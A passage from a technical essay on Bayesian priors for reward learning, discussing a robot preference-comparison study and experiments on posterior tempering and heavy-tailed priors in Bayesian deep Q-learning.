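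The method identifies neglected features from the demonstrations, but it sometimes flags a well-taught one by mistake, discarding a good estimate and resetting the weight's mean to zero. When this happened, the robot performed worse than a version with the correct list until its comparisons had replaced the lost information. The robot can recover from this error because the flat prior leads it to ask about the feature again. Missing a neglected feature should be worse, because the misleading estimate stays in place and the robot is less likely to ask about it.

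In a study with 12 people, the informed prior again gave significantly better rewards after ten comparisons, but Merker and colleagues supplied the correct list of features, so the study didn't test the effect of errors in flagging features. The setting also suits flat priors better than a language model's reward head would. Each simulated scene had only eight features, and the method limited the length of the weight vector to 1, so even the flat prior covered a modest range. With thousands of features and no such limit, a flat prior could waste many more comparisons.

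### When a narrower posterior works better

Van der Vaart and colleagues' results seem to point the other way. They studied Bayesian deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the future reward of each action and the agent explores by Thompson sampling. They narrowed the posterior by raising all of it to the power 1/T, with T below 1. The tempering described earlier, by contrast, weakens only the likelihood and so usually widens the posterior. If the prior and likelihood were right, T = 1 should work best.

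Instead, performance improved as T fell in four simplified Atari games, even in the game used to tune the other settings at T = 1. Each setting was run 50 times. At T = 0, which keeps only the best-fitting weights, the agent also did better on Deep Sea, a task designed to require exploration.

Even at T = 0, the agent had ten separately trained networks running in parallel to choose from, and their disagreement could drive exploration, as in an ordinary ensemble. The result therefore doesn't show that exploration works without uncertainty. Lowering T both narrows the uncertainty and removes random noise from each network's estimates, so the agent may have gained more from better decisions than it lost from narrower uncertainty.

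Van der Vaart and colleagues blame the Gaussian prior and likelihood used to compute the posterior. They trained ordinary Q-learning agents on 18 tasks and found that the networks' weights had heavier tails than a Gaussian, so the usual Gaussian prior gives large weights too little probability. The Gaussian likelihood was also wrong, because prediction errors differed significantly from a normal distribution in every environment they tested, and the shape of the error distribution varied between environments.

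Their simplest remedy was to replace the Gaussian prior with a double exponential one of the same standard deviation. This clearly improved results at T = 1 without any retuning, so the shape of the prior mattered even with its width fixed. A prior fitted to the weights of networks trained on other tasks did better still, and almost eliminated the difference between T = 1 and T = 0 in three of the four games. Neither prior made much difference at T = 0. With a likelihood fitted to each game's actual errors, T = 1 beat T = 0 in three games, but results at both settings were much worse than with the fitted prior alone, and in the fourth game the agent learned nothing. They suspect that the sharply peaked likelihood made training unstable.

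Developers could fit a prior to earlier networks for reward heads too, using heads trained on other preference datasets with the same backbone. The prior would have a realistic width in any direction that at least some of those datasets vary. In a direction that none of them vary, the earlier heads' weights would reflect only their starting values and regularization.
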